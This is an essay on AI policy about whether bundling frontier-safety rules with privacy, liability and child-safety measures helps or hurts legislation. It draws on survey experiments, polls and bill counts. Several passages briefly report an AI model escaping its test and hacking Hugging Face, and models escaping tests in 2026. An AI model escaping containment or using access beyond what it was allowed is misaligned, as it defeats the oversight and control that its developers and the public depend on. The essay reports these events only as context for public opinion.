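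Customer checks also create a conflict between safety and privacy. A developer could verify the identity of anyone who wants unrestricted help with virology or finding software flaws, for example. Age checks under some children's online safety bills would affect far more people, since a service has to check adults to find out who is a child. In 2025 hackers who attacked a contractor for the chat service Discord obtained about 70,000 images of users' identity documents, many of them submitted to prove age. Verifying a few thousand researchers would leave far fewer documents to steal, but the researchers would still lose their anonymity.

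Incident reporting requires less compromise between safety and privacy, because regulators usually need to know how a model behaved and rarely need to know who was using it. Legislators could require companies to remove personal details from reports, as the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 does. They could also allow a short first report, so that companies facing a 72-hour deadline still have time to edit the full report carefully.

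### Lawsuits against platforms and frontier developers

Section 230 covers what other people post, so it probably does not protect most of the text a chatbot produces. The law's sponsors, Cox and Wyden, have both said they did not intend it to. Excluding AI explicitly, as Hawley and Blumenthal proposed, would settle the doubt and help people harmed by a chatbot. It would do less for victims of a cyberattack on a power grid, whose main difficulty would be proving that the developer, and not only the attacker, was responsible.

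KOSA's duty of care would protect a platform's young users, while liability for frontier developers would protect people who may never have used the product. The two can coexist, but companies would respond to them differently. A chatbot company might monitor conversations for signs of self-harm to protect teenagers, which again conflicts with privacy. To prevent a catastrophe, it would spend more on securing its model and testing it before release.

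Liability is a weaker incentive when the damage could exceed what a company can pay. Suppose a model has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $500 billion in damage, and its developer has $50 billion. The expected damage is $500 million a year, but the developer expects to pay only $50 million. A precaution that eliminated the risk for $200 million a year would benefit the public, but the developer would save money by refusing it. Legislators who want that precaution need to require it directly or require insurance large enough to cover the loss.

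Lawsuits can discourage testing, since a test that finds a danger gives plaintiffs evidence that the company knew about it. A legal duty to test stops companies from skipping tests for this reason, but they may then ask for a safe harbour that protects them in court if they follow the federal rules. A broad safe harbour could be bad for both children's advocates and safety groups, because a company might cite its compliance with a rule on testing for weapons risks to resist a claim about a teenager's death. Drafters can prevent this by limiting any safe harbour to the catastrophic harms that the rules cover and expressly preserving other claims.

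### Which conflicts drafting can remove

| Conflict | What drafters can do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports between rivals | Send them to an agency that removes commercial and personal details | Very little |
| Shared safety standards | Open the process to all developers and have officials approve the result | Whether to exclude models that nobody can recall |
| Coordinated slowdown | Put the limit in a statute | Customers wait longer for better products |
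| Compliance costs | Use thresholds, phased duties or charges based on revenue | Small laboratories may build dangerous models with few duties |
| Number of frontier companies | Little | More competition makes limits harder to maintain |
| Monitoring of users | Restrict the purpose, storage and access | Reviewers still read some innocent people's conversations |
| Overlapping liability | Define each harm separately and preserve other claims | Whether following the rules should be a defence |

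Passing separate bills does not remove the conflicts in the last column, because a developer has to obey all the laws at once. ITIF sorted 28 concerns about AI by the remedy it thought each needed, and recommended AI-specific regulation for only four. Giving each concern its own remedy keeps the bills simpler, but it doesn't settle questions such as how long a company may store a suspicious conversation.

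A package at least lets one group of negotiators settle these conflicts. They can instead use vague wording that lets each side claim success, which leaves courts and regulators to decide after the law has passed. Negotiators are most tempted to do this on user monitoring and joint slowdowns, because safety advocates cannot get everything they want on either unless privacy or antitrust campaigners give something up.

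## Whether a wider agenda draws attention away from catastrophic risk

A package covering safety, privacy and antitrust would take more hearings, staff time and public attention than a frontier safety bill alone, even if drafters removed every legal conflict between the three. Some people expect each added subject to leave less time and attention for catastrophic risk. Others expect worry about one AI risk to spread to others, so that a parent alarmed by a chatbot becomes more willing to hear about engineered viruses. Hardly anyone has tested the effect of bundling directly, but experiments on a related question, message tests, polls and legislators' choices give some indirect evidence.

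### Limited attention and spreading concern

The political scientists Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner developed the best-known theory of limited attention, notably in *The Politics of Attention* (2005). A government can handle hundreds of subjects at once by giving them to committees and agencies. But major changes usually need party leaders or a whole chamber, which can take up only a few subjects at a time. Jones and Baumgartner argue that governments therefore neglect a problem for years and then change policy abruptly. Federal budgets fit this pattern. Most programmes' funding barely changes from year to year, but very large changes happen more often than a bell curve would predict.

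The implications for bundling are unclear. A package needs only one place on the floor schedule for several subjects, so it could get a frontier safety measure past the bottleneck. But its subjects compete for the same few people's time while negotiators write it.

The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* states the rival view in its title. One reason to believe it is that many worries about AI involve the same companies, so someone who thinks a company released a harmful chatbot has grounds to doubt its assurances about more dangerous models.

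Suppose a committee that sees AI only as a source of catastrophic risk spends four days a year on it. If interest in jobs, children and privacy raised that to 16 days, catastrophic risk would get more time than before as long as it kept more than four of them. If the committee could not add days, any time spent on the other issues would come out of the original four. Competition for attention should therefore matter more for legislators, who have limited committee time, than for members of the public, who can worry about several harms at once.

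### What Hoes and Gilardi tested

Critics of AI safety campaigners often complain that talk of human extinction distracts people from present harms such as biased software and deepfakes. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three survey experiments with preregistered hypotheses and a total of 10,800 participants.

In Hoes and Gilardi's experiment, one group read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about immediate risks, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines to sound like the New York Times so that the style was constant. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, or how large their impact would be.

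The first study, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. The table gives the estimated effect of the existential-risk headlines, in points on each scale.

| What people rated | Scale | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
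| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi corrected for false positives because they were testing many hypotheses. After the correction, only the two increases for existential harm and the February increase for immediate harm were statistically significant. The best evidence of distraction, the fall of 0.42 in May, narrowly missed significance and did not recur in the larger June study. The headlines made people somewhat more worried about catastrophe but did not reliably reduce their other worries.

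These effects were small, and they came from people paid to take online surveys who read five headlines once. Participants could also rate every harm as serious, so the ratings could not show whether they would put one harm ahead of another when forced to choose.

The bigger limitation for bundling is that Hoes and Gilardi tested whether attention to catastrophe reduces concern about present harms. A safety advocate considering a policy package needs to know the reverse, whether attention to present harms reduces concern about catastrophe. The answer could differ because participants rated immediate harms as much more likely than existential ones, and a firmly held worry may withstand competing concerns better than a weak one.

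Hoes and Gilardi's data could help show whether attention to immediate risks reduces concern about existential ones, because one group read only about immediate risks and also rated existential ones. The article charts that group's ratings but does not estimate how the headlines changed its concern about existential risk. The data are public, so another researcher could calculate this. Published experiments on the question seem to be rare or nonexistent.

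### Messages that begin with familiar harms

Some campaigners want to use familiar harms to win support for AI regulation in general. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that warnings of extinction put people off because they avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. In October 2025 the group, which includes staff of the Seismic Foundation and the Centre for Future Generations, tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans.

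Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. Each message appeared about 3,500 times. Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, especially among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Existential risk came last overall but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

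Asking people to pick the best of four messages is a good way to rank the messages, but it cannot show whether concern spreads from one issue to another. When a respondent picks a message about jobs, the other three lose, even if the respondent cares about all of them. Trippenbach and colleagues expect campaigns on everyday harms to make AI a bigger political issue and so create demand for measures against its risks in general, but their experiment tested only which messages people find compelling. In their focus groups, people who worried about their own jobs rarely connected the worry to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

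Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, planned to measure action more directly by giving groups different harms to read about and then seeing whether they would do something such as sign a petition (Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*). In March 2026 it reported results from 3,467 British adults. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, job loss 58 and human extinction 14, the lowest score. The low score for extinction matches the American test, but the result for jobs does not, so a campaign that chose its partner issue from one country's results could easily choose badly in the other.

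The closest evidence on whether concern spreads from familiar problems to catastrophic risks comes from focus groups. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds, held in July and August, in which participants reacted to a script about AI risk. The researchers planned to build trust by starting with familiar problems such as jobs, privacy and harm to children, and then use that trust to introduce catastrophic risks.

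In July the script backed up its claims about those risks with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which convinced liberals fairly well but not conservatives. Before the August round, the researchers replaced the warnings with the story of OpenAI's model escaping its test and hacking Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious concluded that people needed a real example before they found catastrophic risk plausible.

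Hearing about familiar harms did not make conservatives worry about catastrophe in July, and the Hugging Face incident may have been the main reason they did in August. The two effects can't be separated, because no comparison group heard about the incident without first hearing about jobs and children. The researchers also changed other parts of the script between rounds and did not publish a sample size.

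More important for legislation, participants in the July study supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. The policies were themselves a bundle, combining government testing, incident reports and a way to shut AI systems off in a crisis with more say for citizens over data centres. If the result holds more widely, a frontier safety measure can win support from people who don't share its sponsors' main fear. The child-safety and consumer groups that signed the September 2026 letter may not have shared that fear either, although the letter did name catastrophic risk.

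A better test of bundling would describe a frontier safety bill to one group and the same bill with added provisions on children and jobs to another. Researchers could then ask both groups to divide a fixed budget among AI problems and to say which provision they would fight to keep. Ratings alone wouldn't be enough, because they don't make people choose between priorities as legislators must.

### Which harms voters put first

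Polls from 2026 conflict on which AI harm Americans put first, mostly because the questions differ. In Change Research's *Americans Feel AI's Impact and Worry About the Future*, people answered in their own words and mentioned job loss most often, followed by misinformation. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* cites a Politico poll in which 29% named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern, 24% blackouts and 21% job loss. That question seems to have been about data centres, which would explain why concerns about electricity ranked so high.

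Most pollsters ask about each harm separately, including Pew Research Center (2026), Fox News, YouGov (*Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*) and Quinnipiac University Poll (*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

| Poll | People asked | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | Adults, March | Concern about technology in general | Misinformation 84%, privacy 83%, children's development 79%, end of the human race 41% |
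| Fox News | 1,001 registered voters, April | Whether AI helps or hurts | Privacy: 63% hurts, 13% helps. Job creation: 56% hurts, 21% helps |
| Pew Research Center | 3,488 adults, June | Effect of AI on the number of jobs over 20 years | 71% fewer, 5% more |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Adults, September | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

The rise from 41% to 73% doesn't show a trend, because YouGov asked about any technology, while Quinnipiac asked about AI, after a summer of news about models escaping from tests. When Quinnipiac asked people to choose between two dangers, more were worried about humans using AI to harm humanity (52%) than about autonomous AI agents doing so (33%). Frontier safety laws cover both, so sponsors may win more support by emphasising misuse.

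An AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults in late September gives the most encouraging result for bundling. About eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to prioritise protecting American workers (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers on both, but differed more on environmental harm and competition with other countries. Adding job protections to a frontier bill would therefore probably divide voters by party less than adding environmental rules, whatever unions and employers thought of the details.

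However, calling something a priority takes little commitment. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June. Of these, 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. Since 25% of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two, only about 2% thought it likely and included AI. If the two answers were unrelated, the figure would be 27% of 6%, or about 1.6%. Voters who think extinction likely therefore seem hardly any likelier than others to treat AI as a leading issue, though rounding makes this comparison rough.

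In a March survey, Fox News (2026) found that fewer voters were extremely or very concerned about AI (66%) than about inflation (86%) or healthcare (81%). A candidate who talks about AI is probably taking time from those subjects. For most voters, then, catastrophic AI risk competes for attention more with the cost of living than with privacy or copyright.

The trends do not clearly support either theory. Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in mid-2023. It then stayed between 50% and 52% through June 2026, although AI's effects on jobs and children were constantly in the news. If worry spread easily from one harm to another, the share might have kept rising. But Pew's question measures the balance between worry and excitement, and the last survey came before the July hacking incidents. Worry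 about jobs did rise. Gallup (2026) found that 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025.

There is little evidence that talking about jobs, privacy or children makes people care either less or more about catastrophe. A real incident seems to raise concern more than which topic advocates raise first. Bundling is more likely to affect which measures voters will fight for. A voter who wants a children's chatbot law may be satisfied once Congress passes it, and may not notice that negotiators removed the testing rules.

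### What bill counts can measure

Legislators' attention is easier to observe, since they introduce bills and hold hearings in public, but it is still hard to say what share goes to catastrophic risk. Curl and Rozenshtein sort AI harms into six groups: misinformation, bias, privacy, economic harm, security threats and psychological harm. They acknowledge that the groups overlap. A law on AI pricing, for example, could count under privacy, economic harm and bias. Security threats come closest to catastrophic risk.

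AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies run from Georgetown University, labels documents by the harms they address. A broad label such as harm to health or safety could cover both a faulty medical device and an engineered pandemic, so counting documents by label would overstate the attention given to catastrophic risk.

By direct count, frontier safety measures are a small share of AI legislation. The frontier laws of California and New York made up little more than 1% of the AI laws that states enacted in 2025. The sections that Bullock thought noteworthy for catastrophic risk made up 11% of the Great American AI Act. If the FRONTIER Act was among the AI bills that House committees approved in the summer of 2026, it made up 9% of them.

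These shares are poor measures of neglect, partly because frontier safety needs fewer laws. A handful of developers sell the same models everywhere, so a law in California can change how they work across the country. But a state that wants to prosecute people who make deepfakes needs its own law. Curl and Rozenshtein report that nearly all states have banned sexual deepfakes made without consent, and that over half have laws on deceptive AI in election campaigns. Fifty short copies of one such law would outnumber the three frontier laws, but that wouldn't mean legislators had worked harder on deepfakes.

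A count also gives a two-page bill that nobody read the same weight as one that a legislature debated for months. A count of enacted laws leaves out SB 1047, which occupied California's legislature, its governor and much of the AI industry in 2024. A package with a strong testing rule counts the same as one whose sponsors removed the rule before the vote.

Most importantly, counts of bills and laws don't show what legislators would have done with a narrower agenda. The number of state AI bills nearly doubled between 2024 and 2025, and the number of enacted frontier laws rose from zero to two. This looks more like growing attention to all AI issues than like other issues displacing catastrophic risk. But more capable models may have caused both increases, and nobody knows how many frontier laws states would have enacted without deepfakes and chatbots on the agenda.

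Jones and Baumgartner measure attention partly by classifying decades of congressional hearings by subject. Classifying AI hearings the same way, and recording their length and the questions asked, would be more informative than counting bills. It would show, for example, whether senators at a hearing on AI safety spent most of their time asking about chatbots.

### The Senate roadmap and the committee calendar

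The Senate's AI roadmap of May 2024 treated catastrophic risk as one topic among many. After nine private forums with executives, researchers and campaigners, including one with "doomsday scenarios" in its title, Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, wrote the roadmap with Mike Rounds, Martin Heinrich and Todd Young. It had sections on innovation, work, elections, privacy, copyright and national security, among others, and only one on safeguarding against AI risks.

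The senators were far more specific about funding than about risk. They called for at least $32 billion a year for non-defence AI research. They asked committees to "consider a capabilities-based AI risk regime" for the most capable systems, which would take short-, medium- and long-term risks into account. For most other risks, they preferred rules on particular uses.

The Future of Life Institute's *Implementing the Senate AI Roadmap* (2024) praised the senators for recognising how uncertain the effects of much more capable AI were. The institute, which campaigns for strict controls on advanced AI, objected that leaving the details to committees could delay legislation until it was too late. It thought rules on particular uses would suit most AI, such as a system built only for financial forecasting, but would fail for a general-purpose model that works in schools, hospitals and armies.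 It proposed licences, independent audits and a central regulator for general-purpose models.

The institute was right about the delay, since Congress still has not passed a law on frontier AI. But the roadmap left most other subjects to committees too, and Congress has enacted little on privacy or copyright since. Senate leaders would also have been unlikely to give the possibility of an AI catastrophe an official forum without such a broad exercise. The roadmap probably raised the standing of catastrophic risk without giving it priority.

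*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers the claim that talk of extinction makes political leaders focus on future dangers and neglect present ones, and finds it largely unsupported. It cites Newsom's veto of SB 1047 as an example, but the veto is weak evidence because California's legislature had already spent months on the bill. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) is more careful, noting that Hoes and Gilardi's results count against distraction in individuals but don't settle what happens to regulators' attention, research funding or expertise. Nor do the results settle whether adding present harms to a frontier AI bill would draw legislators' attention away from catastrophic risk.

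The clearest cases of displacement come from committee calendars. Cruz's session on AI was cancelled and gave way to children's online safety, and the Canadian committee got stuck on the privacy tribunal and never reached AIDA. These are only two cases, but they fit the idea that limited attention matters most where a few people have to take up subjects one after another.

Legislators' attention can also spread from one technology issue to another. Blumenthal and Hawley both criticized the platforms before they proposed licensing AI models. Their example suggests that the older agendas can lead a legislator to frontier safety, but legislators who were already willing to regulate technology companies were the most likely to make that move.

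Campaigners can also approach legislators about catastrophic risk alone. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* (2026) reports that the British campaign group ControlAI started with no contacts in December 2024. In sixteen months, with about three full-time policy advisers, it persuaded 125 parliamentarians from several parties to sign a statement that named the risk of extinction and called for binding rules on the most powerful systems. It also led two debates in the House of Lords and a cross-party amendment to a government bill. A message about extinction may work in a half-hour meeting where a legislator can ask questions, even if it is a poor message for a petition.

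Signing a statement takes a legislator much less time than working on a bill, and British ministers still oppose a law that would require testing before release. Frontier safety advocates therefore may not need a wider agenda to get legislators to listen, but they still have to compete for committee days and floor time. A package can help them get floor time, but during drafting they have reason to ask for separate hearings on the frontier provisions and for a few committee staff who work only on those provisions.
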